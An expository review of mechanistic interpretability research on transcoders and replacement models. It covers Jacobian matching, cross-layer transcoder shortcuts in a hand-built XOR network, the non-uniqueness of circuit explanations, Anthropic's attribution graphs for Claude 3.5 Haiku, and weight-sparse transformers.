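Someone who studied this transcoder would wrongly conclude both that the network had memorised p and that, near p, each of the first three outputs depends on all three inputs.

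### Matching the derivatives

The second row of the table suggests a remedy. The two mechanisms agree at p but respond differently when x1 changes slightly. A layer's Jacobian lists all such responses as the rate at which each output changes with each input. At p, the original's Jacobian for the first three numbers has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because each output depends only on its own input, whereas the memorising unit's Jacobian has a one in all nine places.

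Olah added a term to the training objective that penalises the squared difference between the two Jacobians:

‖J(original) − J(transcoder)‖²

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, each Jacobian has a million entries, so computing this in full would take a great deal of computation. Olah instead picked random directions and compared how the two layers responded to a small change to the input in each direction, which gives the same result on average. With this term, the memorising unit disappeared, but the three ordinary units were still slightly inaccurate.

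A good reason to compare Jacobians instead of weights is that two layers can have different weights and still work identically. For instance, their units may be in a different order, or a unit in one layer may have twice the input weights and half the output weights of its counterpart in the other. These differences don't affect the Jacobian of a ReLU layer. It is the sum of the products of the active units' input and output weights, so it also reflects which units are active together.

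Olah presents this work as preliminary and points out two problems. First, a transcoder can make the Jacobians match artificially by giving a unit very large weights and a very negative constant. Such a unit is barely active, so it may incur little penalty, but its derivatives are still steep. Second, a perfect match may not be desirable in larger networks. Many researchers think that these networks spread each feature over several neurons, which also help to represent other features. If a feature is spread over ten neurons, Olah expects the Jacobian to contain one strong response that belongs to the feature and nine weak ones that are side effects. A transcoder that copied the side effects would be harder to read and no more informative. The mismatch is also a practical problem in language models. *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (Lindsey, Chen and colleagues) reports that it seems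 to grow with the size of the transcoder, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) finds it mainly in units that do not correspond to a single neuron.

A transcoder can miss a layer's true units even when it has the right width and sparsity. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories and built its MLP layers like transcoders, with 8,192 units of which only eight could be active at once. They then trained a separate transcoder, with the same width and limit, to imitate one of these layers. Its normalised error was only 1%. But when they matched each true unit with the transcoder unit whose output weights were most similar, the average cosine similarity was 0.709, where 1 means the weights point in the same direction.

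### A two-step network translated into one step

Olah notes that an ordinary transcoder can differ only so much from the original network, because it has to reproduce that network's state after every layer. Similarly, if two sorting programs had to have the same memory contents after every step, they would probably be the same program.

The units of a cross-layer transcoder read from one layer but can write to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. Researchers introduced it because several layers in a row sometimes strengthen the same feature, and ordinary transcoders then represent that feature again in each of those layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes what can go wrong with this design.

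The test case is a hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The inputs are 1 for true and −1 for false, and the first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

One of e and f is active if a and b differ, and one of g and h is active if c and d differ. The second layer has a single neuron, which is active only if both pairs differ:

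i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a = 1, b = −1, c = −1 and d = 1, then e = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 and h = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1, while f and g are zero. The total in the second layer is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the answer is true. If d changes to −1, h drops to zero, the total is 1 − 1 = 0, and the answer is false.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 units at each layer. With a strong enough penalty, it became a lookup table that reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, using eight first-layer units and no second-layer units. Four of the eight each activate on one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and output the intermediate values and the final answer together. The other four activate when the two values in one of the pairs are equal, and cancel the corresponding intermediate values. An ordinary transcoder trained on the same network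 also matched the outputs perfectly, but it kept the second step, with second-layer units that depended only on e, f, g and h.

In the original, i depends on e, f, g and h. In the lookup table, i comes directly from the inputs. The difference shows up if someone ablates e:

| Inputs a, b, c, d | e | f | g | h | i in the original | i according to the lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, −1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
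| 1, −1, −1, −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, −1, −1, 1, with e switched off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The researchers also propose breaking the connection between the layers to test whether a cross-layer unit is legitimate. If two layers merely strengthen the same feature, the feature should survive the break. Here the break destroys the answer, so the second layer was computing something new from its input.

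The training objective favors the shortcut because it penalizes active units but hardly penalizes writing to more layers. Some cross-layer transcoders only cap the number of active units, so writing to extra layers adds no penalty. Others penalize each active unit by the overall strength of its writing, calculated as the length of one vector that combines its writing to every layer. By Pythagoras's theorem, a unit that writes with strength 1 to two layers then has a penalty of √2, or about 1.41, while two units that each write with strength 1 to one layer have a total penalty of 2. With nine layers, the penalties are 3 for the single unit and 9 for nine separate units. One early unit that writes everywhere therefore has a smaller penalty than a chain of units that follows the original network's steps, and nothing in the objective rewards keeping those steps.

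The researchers suggest penalizing each layer separately, so that writing to nine layers adds a penalty of 9. This would remove the reduced penalty for writing to several layers, but it would not give the faithful version a lower penalty than the shortcut.

A lookup table can easily reproduce the behavior of a network with only 16 possible inputs. If the network checked ten pairs instead of two, the answer would be true for 1,024 input combinations. A table with a unit for each would be far larger than the 21 neurons needed to compute the answer in two steps. The researchers acknowledge that larger problems may force a translation to keep the intermediate steps, but they also report signs of the same shortcut in language models.

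### Thousands of explanations for one small network

In these two cases, researchers could reject the wrong translation because they already had the right one. Usually they have only their tests, so it matters whether more than one explanation can pass. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated this with a network of two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute the XOR of two inputs, A and B. They searched the network exhaustively for explanations in terms of logic gates.

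Some researchers first look for a circuit that does the job and then interpret its neurons. Others begin with an algorithm and look for the places where the network might carry it out. Méloux and colleagues tried both approaches and found that neither led to a unique answer at either stage:

| What might not be unique | Test | Explanations that passed perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit | It gives every correct answer without the rest of the network | 85 circuits |
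| The interpretation of a circuit | Each neuron's values fit the logic gate assigned to it | 536 per circuit, on average |
| The algorithm | Swapping values between runs has the effect the algorithm predicts | Both of the two algorithms tested |
| The algorithm's location in the network | The same swapping test | 159 locations for the two algorithms together |

The first approach yields 45,543 explanations and the second yields 159. The two algorithms are "A or B, and not both" and "A without B, or B without A". They give the same answers but compute different intermediate results.

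The swapping test is stricter than checking whether outputs match. A researcher runs the network on one input and records the values of some neurons, then runs it on another input with those neurons set to the recorded values. If the neurons hold the result of "A or B", for example, the network's output should change exactly as the algorithm's output would if that result were changed in the algorithm.

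The numbers are large partly because a neuron's output is continuous, so someone has to choose a cutoff between false and true. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 when both inputs are false, 1 when one is true and 2 when both are. The neuron computes "A or B" if the cutoff is 0.5 and "A and B" if it is 1.5. In one of Méloux and colleagues' networks, the same neuron counted as an "implies" gate with a cutoff of 0.151 and as a NOT or NOR gate with a cutoff of 0.397. Each choice changes what the later neurons must be computing, which multiplies the number of possible interpretations.

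The totals overstate the number of distinct accounts. In another network of the same size, four of 56 formulas for XOR passed the swapping test. Two of the four were "(A or B) and not (A and B)" and "not ((A and B) or not (A or B))", which are the same statement in different words and were assigned to the same neurons. Even without such duplicates, the tests cannot distinguish between two algorithms with different intermediate steps.

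The problem also got worse as the networks grew. When Méloux and colleagues increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first approach. None of the networks had only one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, up to about four gates, perhaps because it had fewer neurons available for each. Larger networks are impossible to search completely, but some evidence suggests they have the same problem. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found separate sets of neurons in small language models that could each flip the same answer, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports interchangeable circuits in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

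*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example of why choosing the simplest explanation does not settle which one is right. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit containing only A gives all the right outputs, as does one containing only B. The two circuits are equally simple and mirror images of each other, so we cannot use a general preference for simplicity to choose between them.

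Interventions can rule out the incomplete circuits. If X is 0 and a researcher forces A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B would output 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, leaving only the explanation that contains both neurons. Further interventions can only reduce the number of surviving explanations. It was obvious in this example which neurons to force, but finding the right interventions in a large network is an unsolved problem. An intervention test can also leave many candidates, as it did with the 159 locations in the XOR network.

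### Whether correct predictions are enough

Several explanations of the same network can be compatible. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that interpretations cannot be unique, because each depends on the level of detail chosen. A network counts as an interpretation of itself, though a useless one. An account of an engine in terms of pistons doesn't contradict one in terms of molecules. Méloux and colleagues excluded this kind of variety by fixing both the behaviour to explain and the type of explanation, so most of the accounts they counted do conflict.

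They still leave open whether the conflict matters. Someone who wants explanations only to predict and control a network can accept several that work equally well. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, posit different underlying entities but give identical predictions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes this practical view, but adds that anyone who believes a network runs one particular algorithm needs evidence that singles it out.

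One critic of the XOR experiment suggested testing the cross-layer transcoder on inputs other than 1 and −1, and said that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about how a network will behave on new inputs. Georg Lange, one of the researchers behind the experiment, agreed that a faithful translation should do well on new inputs but thought that faithfulness requires more. Two models could both multiply any pair of numbers correctly but work differently inside, one using repeated addition and the other the method taught in school. Another objection was that it hardly matters which circuit someone looks at if a one-step version can do everything. Lange replied that people are supposed to learn from a transcoder how the original network solved the task.

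The XOR network itself can supply a case like Lange's. This one-step formula uses four units, one for each combination of inputs that makes the answer true:

i = ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) + ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3) + ReLU(b − a + c − d − 3) + ReLU(b − a − c + d − 3)

The formula agrees with the two-step network on the 16 original inputs and on every fraction between −1 and 1. In that range, both output zero unless a differs from b by more than 1 and c differs from d by more than 1. When they do, both output the sum of the two differences minus 3, or zero if that is negative. The trained transcoder may match less well between the 16 inputs, but the formula would pass the critic's test on inputs in that range. It fails outside that range, for example when a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 0, where the original outputs 1 and the formula outputs 0.

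The critic's standard is reasonable for someone who will only give the network new inputs, but too narrow for someone who might change the network. Suppose a fault changes the stored value of 7 × 8 to 54 in both of Lange's models. The model that uses the school method will output 134 for 17 × 8, while the model that adds 17 eight times never looks up 7 × 8 and still outputs 136. Predicting the effect of the fault requires knowing which method the model uses. Similarly, the one-step formula cannot predict what happens to the XOR network when e is switched off, and no test on ordinary inputs between −1 and 1 would have revealed this. The clock and pizza networks had already been tested on every possible input.

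Faithfulness also matters on the critic's own terms, because nobody can test a large network on every input it might receive. Olah's main worry about unfaithful transcoders is that they may behave differently from the original network on inputs unlike those used in training. The memorising unit reproduced p exactly, and the problem showed only on lists slightly different from p.

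## Transcoders as replacements inside language models

Nobody knows a language model's true mechanism in advance, and researchers build transcoders to find it. They swap the model's MLP layers for transcoders and study the resulting replacement model instead of the original.

### How a transcoder replaces an MLP layer

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For every token it holds a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each attention layer and each MLP layer reads this list and adds its own output to it. The neurons in an MLP layer are hard to label, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, therefore train a wider layer to do the same job:

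z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the list of numbers that the MLP layer receives. Each row of W_enc sets what one unit responds to, and the matching column of W_dec sets what that unit adds to the output. Researchers call these units features. Training minimises

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term measures how far the transcoder's output is from the layer's. The second adds up the activity of all the features, so a feature stays at zero unless it improves the match. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse match.

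To test whether people can interpret the transcoder's features, Dunefsky and colleagues looked at the texts that most strongly activated 50 randomly chosen features. They mixed these with 50 features from a sparse autoencoder so that they did not know which was which. They saw a clear pattern for 41 of the transcoder's features, a possible one for eight and none for one. The sparse autoencoder's results were similar, at 38, eight and four. The researchers call this test an imperfect proxy, since a feature's strongest examples may not be typical of it.

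### Why the effects add up on one prompt

Take a feature in an early layer and another in a later layer at the same token. The early one adds its column of W_dec, multiplied by its activity, to the residual stream. The later one multiplies the residual stream by its row of W_enc. The direct effect of one on the other is therefore

activity of the early feature × (its column of W_dec · the later feature's row of W_enc)

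The part in brackets is a constant. If it is 0.5, an activity of 4 adds 2 to the later feature's total, and an activity of 8 adds 4. This proportionality makes small linear models easy to follow. Sparse autoencoders lack it because they only re-express a layer's activity. The path from one of their features to the next still runs through the MLP layer's neurons, and its strength varies with the text.

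Researchers can use the fixed numbers to work out what a feature responds to without looking at any text. Dunefsky and colleagues calculated the direct effect of every token in the vocabulary on one feature in the small language model GPT-2. The highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature apparently responds to European surnames, mainly Polish ones.

Attention is also nonlinear, and so is the normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Suppose attention passes on 25% of what the early feature wrote at a previous word. The effect is then 0.25 × 0.5 × activity. But changing the feature may also change the 25%, in which case doubling the activity no longer doubles the effect.

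Researchers avoid this by working on one prompt at a time. They run the original model on the prompt, record the attention weights and the divisors, and hold them fixed. The steps between two features then involve only multiplying by constants and adding. The only remaining nonlinearity is each feature's cutoff, below which the feature stays at zero.

Freezing attention leaves part of the explanation out. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The method traces the prediction "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally", but it cannot explain why attention selected that word. In another example, a model was asked which year the Second World War ended and given three options. The method traced the answer B to a feature that was active on the correct option, but did not show how the model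 identified 1945 as correct.

### Few active, many in total

Transcoders can still have many more weights than the language model itself. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a transcoder with 163,840 features for every layer of the Qwen-3 language models. The smallest of these models has 0.6 billion parameters, 28 layers and a residual stream of 1,024 numbers. Each feature needs 1,024 weights to read the stream and another 1,024 to write to it, so the 28 transcoders have about 9.4 billion weights in total, some 16 times as many as the model. The transcoders for the 14-billion-parameter model have 67 billion weights.

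Few of a transcoder's features are active at once. The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active per token. This translation made the model more complicated if complexity is measured by parameters, but far simpler if it is measured by active features.

Researchers have argued about whether to count only the active features or all of them. In *Sparsify*, Sharkey (2024) proposed judging translations by how accurately and briefly they describe the network, and held that penalising active features shortens the description. The proposal concerned sparse autoencoders, but transcoders raise the same problem. In the comments on *Sparsify*, a critic whom Sharkey addresses as Erik objected that the method adds features and loses accuracy, so the description gets longer. If a loss of accuracy is acceptable,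 one could shorten the description just as well by "training a smaller model". And with enough features, only one would have to be active for each text, which plainly would not help anyone.

Sharkey replied that an explanation should describe the network together with the data it processes. A text usually combines features that someone has already described, so its description can be short. Giving every text its own feature would fail by this standard, because the list of features would grow as fast as the data. A smaller network that performed equally well would have to pack the same computations more tightly, and describing what it does with each text would take just as long.

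This addresses the point about one feature per text, but does not fully address the one about smaller models, because Erik's smaller network would perform worse than the original, as the translation does, while Sharkey assumed it would perform equally well. Sharkey also accepted that the features are a longer description than the neurons if only the network is counted, and had no formal definition of the alternative. Another commenter suggested using the length of a formal proof, as Gross and colleagues did.

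Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, concede that optimising only for accuracy and few active features leads to extremely wide translations, and propose measuring the length of the description directly. This differs from counting active features. Picking out one feature among 10 million takes about 23 yes-or-no answers, so naming the 88 active ones takes roughly 2,000. If each of a billion texts had its own feature, 30 answers would be enough, but the reader would first need a billion labels.

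A complete description may be out of reach for people by any measure. One participant in the same discussion estimated that the manual for a 10-terabyte model could run to 10 terabytes, or about ten million books the length of *Moby-Dick*, and that describing the model in human concepts might shorten the manual by a factor of 100. Sharkey answered that AI systems could do much of the reading, and that many purposes need only a tiny part of the description. Checking a model for deception, for instance, might require explaining only a millionth of it.

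### Anthropic's replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues work at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. They trained cross-layer transcoders for the 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The substitute for the output of MLP layer ℓ is a sum over that layer and the ones before it:

ŷ(ℓ) = W(1→ℓ) a(1) + W(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here a(k) lists the activity of the features in layer k, and W(k→ℓ) holds the weights with which they write to layer ℓ.

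Replacing all the MLP layers of the 18-layer model in this way produced a model whose most likely next token matched the original's in about 50% of cases. The test was deliberately hard. It included only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would be higher. Still, a replacement that disagrees with the original on half of the difficult cases is a poor guide to how the original handles them. Errors also build up, because each layer's features receive input that earlier replacements have already distorted.

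For a single prompt, the researchers remove the disagreement by adding error terms. If a layer outputs 10 and the transcoder outputs 9, they add a constant 1. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026), which applies the method to image generators, describes the whole construction as three substitutions: fixed divisors in the normalisation, fixed attention weights, and a transcoder plus its error in place of each MLP layer. None of these substitutions changes the output for that input.

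The exact match is no evidence that the transcoder is any good, because a transcoder that always output zero would match equally well with an error term of 10. The error term is also correct only for that prompt. If a change upstream made the layer output 6 and the transcoder 4.5, adding the same error term of 1 would give 5.5 instead of 6.

The amount of influence that passes through the error terms is more informative. Error terms have no label and no inputs of their own, so an explanation can't be traced back past one. For one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues could trace 61% of the influence on the output back to the input through the features of a cross-layer transcoder, but only 37% with separate transcoders for each layer. In another case, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for password-stealing malware that was written in scrambled capitals. Almost everything active on the scrambled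 words was an error term, so the researchers could not tell how the model had recognised the request.

The result for one prompt is a graph. Its nodes are the tokens, active features, error terms and possible outputs, and its arrows are the linear effects between them. Even a short prompt can give millions of arrows, so the researchers remove the less influential parts. For a prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym, they report how much of the important nodes' input the graph still accounts for:

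| Nodes kept | Share accounted for |
|---|---|
| 236 | 87% |
| 137 | 83% |
| 55 | 70% |
| 27 | 58% |

A person could study 27 nodes, but by then more than 40% is missing. Ameisen and colleagues make their diagrams readable by grouping similar features by hand and leaving out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features for "this is a math problem". They did not measure how much of the model's behaviour these final diagrams account for. Defenders of translation can therefore claim a short linear account of the model's behaviour on one prompt, but its accuracy depends on choices that nobody has fully tested.

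### Changing Texas to California

Since the error terms guarantee the right output, only experiments on the original model can test the graph. In the best-known experiment, from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the graph, a feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced this feature with one for California in the original model, the model answered "Sacramento". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) uses this experiment as its benchmark for a good test.

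This is the same kind of test as switching off e in the XOR network. If the model had stored "Dallas" and "Austin" as a single fact, without using the state, replacing Texas with California should have made no difference. The result shows that later layers turn a state into its capital. But the model could still have a direct route from Dallas to Austin as well, which the California feature overrode.

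Ameisen and colleagues found a less clear case when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the sum at about 92. Another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers inverted the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had used the last digit of 9 + 9. But inverting the features for the final 9 gave 91, although 6 + 6 ends in 2. The graph correctly separated the last digit from the approximate size, but it did not reliably predict the actual answer.

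The same study explains why the model needs an intermediate step. If a unit reads the two numbers directly, its total is the sum of what it receives from each. Its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore add up to the same amount as its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two totals are both positive, at least one of the other two must be positive as well. So no such unit can respond to every pair that adds up to 5 and to nothing else. This limit applies to the original model's neurons as well as the transcoder's features, so it does not depend on the translation.

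Across many features, a feature's influence in the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating it in the original model. The replacement also predicted fairly well how a change would alter the next layer, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but its errors grew considerably over further layers. Larger transcoders matched the outputs better but were, if anything, slightly worse at predicting the effects of changes. Most of the tests on individual prompts were also coarse. The researchers usually changed several features together, chose the range of layers where the effect was largest, and checked whether other features went up or down.

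### Why fidelity figures differ

Several studies from 2026 report how closely transcoders match language models, and their figures are far apart:

| Study | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues | Most likely next token in four Qwen-3 models | The same for 97.3% to 98.7% of prompts |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Output of one MLP layer in a small model | 1% error |
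| Shabalin and Piotrowski | Response of one Gemma 3 layer to small changes in its input | Similarity of about 0.3, where 1 is perfect |

The first figure is much higher than Anthropic's 50%, but the two tests have little in common. Ameisen and colleagues selected varied text on which the original model's predictions were uncertain. Mao and colleagues used 50 prompts for each of three tasks in which an AI agent manages its memory. Every prompt followed a template and ended partway through an answer. In one task, only four continuations were allowed: add, update, delete or none. Even a rough copy of the original model can easily make the same choice.

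The sample is also small. With 150 prompts per model, 98.7% means that the replacement agreed on 148 prompts, and 97.3% means that it agreed on 146. Mao and colleagues include error terms in the replacement models they use for tracing, and do not state whether they left those terms out when they measured agreement. If they kept them, the high agreement would not be evidence that the transcoders are good. Yet they use this agreement to argue that poor transcoders cannot explain why they found no sign of two of the three tasks' circuits in the smallest model.

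In the other two rows, the 1% error measures how well the transcoder reproduces a layer's output on typical text. The 0.3 similarity compares Jacobians, which can be wrong even when the outputs match, as with Olah's memorising unit. The agreement rate is the relevant figure for predicting the next token, but the Jacobians and the interventions are more informative about which features cause which.

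### A layer rewritten in English

A reader understands a transcoder through the labels on its features, so the labels ought to be good enough to run it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tested this on the sixth MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. The procedure was:

1. Train a transcoder with 32,768 features, exactly 32 of them active on any token.
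2. Have a language model write a one-sentence description of each feature from texts that activate it.
3. Give each description and a new text to another language model, Llama 3 8B, and ask how active the feature should be, from zero to ten.
4. Rescale the answers so that each feature is active about as often and as strongly as in reality.
5. Keep the 32 highest values and let the transcoder turn them into the layer's output as usual.

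The English descriptions replaced only the half of the transcoder that reads the input, and the weights that produce the output stayed the same. Even so, the model's predictions were about as bad as when the researchers set that output to zero. Inserting the transcoder alone had already reduced the model to the level it had reached after 25% of its training. With the English descriptions, it fell to the level it had reached after 10% to 15%.

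The descriptions were too vague. Llama correctly classified about 80% of the inactive features as inactive, but with 32,768 features, the remaining 20% amounts to more than 6,500 false alarms, against 32 active features. Even correctly classifying 99% of the inactive features would leave about ten false alarms for each active one. The rescaling removed most of the false alarms, but also many features that Llama had correctly identified as active.

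This is a much worse result than Olah had with the hand-written curve circuit. It shows that a label can fit a feature's strongest examples and still be far from describing what the feature does. Ameisen and colleagues made similar mistakes when labeling features by hand. They looked at example texts and concluded that a feature was for any sum ending in 5, when it was actually for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". They noticed the mistake only because they could plot the feature's activity for every addition problem.

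The experiment does not show that English descriptions must fail. Llama 3 8B is far weaker than current models, and a more accurate version of the rescaling worked better than setting the output to zero. Paulo and Belrose suggest writing more specific descriptions by contrasting each feature with others that resemble it.

In natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, one copy of the model describes its internal state in a few phrases instead of using a fixed list of features. A second copy tries to reconstruct the state from the description. According to Šekrst and Geld, the reconstructions capture 60% to 80% of the variation. They object that a description can contain enough information to identify a state without correctly explaining what the state does, since the second copy only needs wording that lets it pick out the right numbers.

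### Neurons in disguise

Shabalin and Piotrowski (October 2026) found that many transcoder features closely match individual neurons, although researchers developed transcoders because they thought neurons were the wrong units to study. They examined 13 published transcoders for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and looked for features whose reading and writing weights both pointed in nearly the same direction as those of one neuron. These "neuron features" make up a minority of any transcoder, but they are active more than ten times as often as the rest. In the later layers of most models, they account for about half or more of all feature activity.

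They also seem to be the part that tells researchers something about the original. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random starting weights, and counted how many features turned up in both:

| Features in the transcoder | Also found in the second run | Of those, neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
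| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

The original layer has 20,480 neurons, counting each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. Making the transcoder about 30 times larger only slightly more than doubled the number of repeatable features, so nearly all of the extra features depended on the starting weights. In one type of transcoder, many features that did not match a neuron had hardly moved from their random starting directions.

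The Jacobians support the same conclusion. The neuron features alone matched the original layer's Jacobian as well as the whole transcoder did, with a similarity of about 0.3, compared with about 0.05 for the other features together. In published transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B, removing the contributions of the neuron features involved in adding numbers reduced the model's accuracy on sums from 94.3% to 30.6%.

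This suggests a simpler translation: keep the few dozen most active neurons at each token and set the others to zero. Without any correction, this harms the model badly. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore trained a linear correction, which multiplies the pruned layer's output by a single matrix. With it, the model's predicted probabilities were closer to the original's than with a transcoder, although the layer's output was further off. Evidently, some of what a transcoder reproduces accurately makes no difference to the model's predictions.

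This considerably weakens the objection that people understand only the substitute. The remaining neurons are parts of the original model, with their original weights, so there is no doubt that they correspond to something in it. But they are harder to interpret than transcoder features. A neuron's strongest responses are about as easy to label as a transcoder feature's, but its weaker ones often mix unrelated subjects. Neurons also miss fine distinctions. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for units that detect particular two-word phrases. The text that most activated the best transcoder feature contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with close to zero for neurons.

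Their evidence against the other features is inconclusive, because a feature that does not reappear may still belong to one of several valid ways to divide up the same computation. One XOR network, for example, had thousands of explanations. They tested faithfulness through Jacobians and did not compare interventions. A second type of transcoder also contained many repeatable features that were not neurons, and they have not yet worked out what these are.

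### Skipped steps in GPT-2 and Gemma

Shabalin and Piotrowski mostly studied transcoders for single layers. The cross-layer kind that Anthropic used can also skip steps, as it did with the XOR network. Georg Lange and colleagues, who ran that experiment, looked for the same pattern in real language models.

They trained a cross-layer transcoder and a set of single-layer transcoders on GPT-2, with 10,000 features per layer and the same average number of active features. The number of active features was similar across layers in the single-layer transcoders, but in the cross-layer transcoder the first layer often had more than three times as many as later ones. For Gemma 2 2B, they used published transcoders and measured how much each layer contributed to the predicted token. The contributions were spread evenly over the model with single-layer transcoders, while nearly all came from the first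 two layers with the cross-layer one.

This would be expected if early features were doing the work of later ones, but how much each layer really contributes is unknown. The researchers therefore examined one prediction in detail. The MIT licence, a standard text that accompanies free software, contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", and Gemma predicts "sell" with near certainty. The single-layer transcoders showed two groups of features contributing to this prediction, one for words about selling and another for verbs in the present tense. The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to the verb features, and its graph made the prediction look like simple recall of a memorised text.

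The verb features are not specific to the licence, since they also became active in 11 of 20 newly written prompts with lists of present-tense verbs, and in none of 20 prompts without such lists. When the researchers reversed the features slightly in the original model, it predicted "selling" instead of "sell". They got similar results with a licence they had made up. This is fairly good evidence that Gemma uses some general grammar here and that the cross-layer transcoder left it out. The researchers acknowledge that Gemma may instead recall the licence by rote, in which case the single-layer transcoders introduced an intermediate step that Gemma does not use.

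Ameisen and colleagues had noticed the same risk. When they asked the model for the country that goes with Copenhagen, single-layer transcoders showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in the first layer. This much shorter graph is harmless if the later layers only repeat the earlier ones. But features for Copenhagen and Denmark also seemed to strengthen each other from layer to layer, and the shorter graph didn't show this. Shabalin and Piotrowski add that, in two published cross-layer transcoders, the features that wrote most to later layers least resembled any neuron.

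Lange and the others suggested a separate penalty for each layer, but this may not be enough. A researcher who tried it on Qwen-3 reported little change in how the active features were distributed across the layers.

### What the explanation is about

Šekrst and Geld conclude that an explanation obtained from a replacement model is first of all an explanation of that model. It applies to the original only if the replacement is faithful, and the usual test, checking that the two models' outputs match, cannot establish faithfulness. They compare this to biology, where scientists study mice or flies to learn about other species. Biologists have long discussed when findings about one species apply to another, but they think interpretability researchers adopted the practice without that discussion.

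They concede that the Dallas test narrows the gap. The features come from the transcoder, but the original model gave the answer "Sacramento". If the transcoder had misrepresented the computation, it would probably have predicted effects that the original model did not show. In their words, the issue is "reduced and not removed", because the researchers still manipulated the transcoder's feature.

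How far interventions answer Šekrst and Geld's objection depends on the feature. If the feature is essentially one of the original network's neurons, researchers who intervene on it have manipulated a real part of that network, and the objection has little force. If the feature would not have appeared with different starting weights, a successful intervention shows that the original network responds to that pattern of numbers, but not that it uses the pattern as a unit. The objection is strongest for the many features in a graph that no one has tested.

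Testing every graph is not practical, because each one already takes a great deal of human work, and a commercial model has millions of features and answers billions of prompts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists the "proxy fidelity problem" among its open problems. Some researchers prefer to avoid the problem by training models that need no substitute. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models in which nearly all the weights are zero and the circuits are about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model of equal quality.

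## Language models built from sparse or bilinear parts

If people could read a model directly, the objection that they understand only a substitute would not apply. Researchers have tried two ways of training such language models. Sparse models have very few connections between units, but the units stay nonlinear. Bilinear models keep all the connections and replace the units' cutoffs with multiplication, which makes them much closer to linear. In their reply, the defenders asked for both few parameters and linear effects, so these models show how much each helps on its own.

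### One weight in a thousand

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a paper from OpenAI, trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. It gradually reduced the number of weights kept, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron in these models reads from only a few of the numbers in the residual stream, whereas a neuron in an ordinary transformer reads from all of them, so the model has less opportunity to spread one concept over many neurons.

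The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of parts that could still do it with every other part fixed at its average value. This search found the circuits that were 16 times smaller than an ordinary model's, measured by number of connections.

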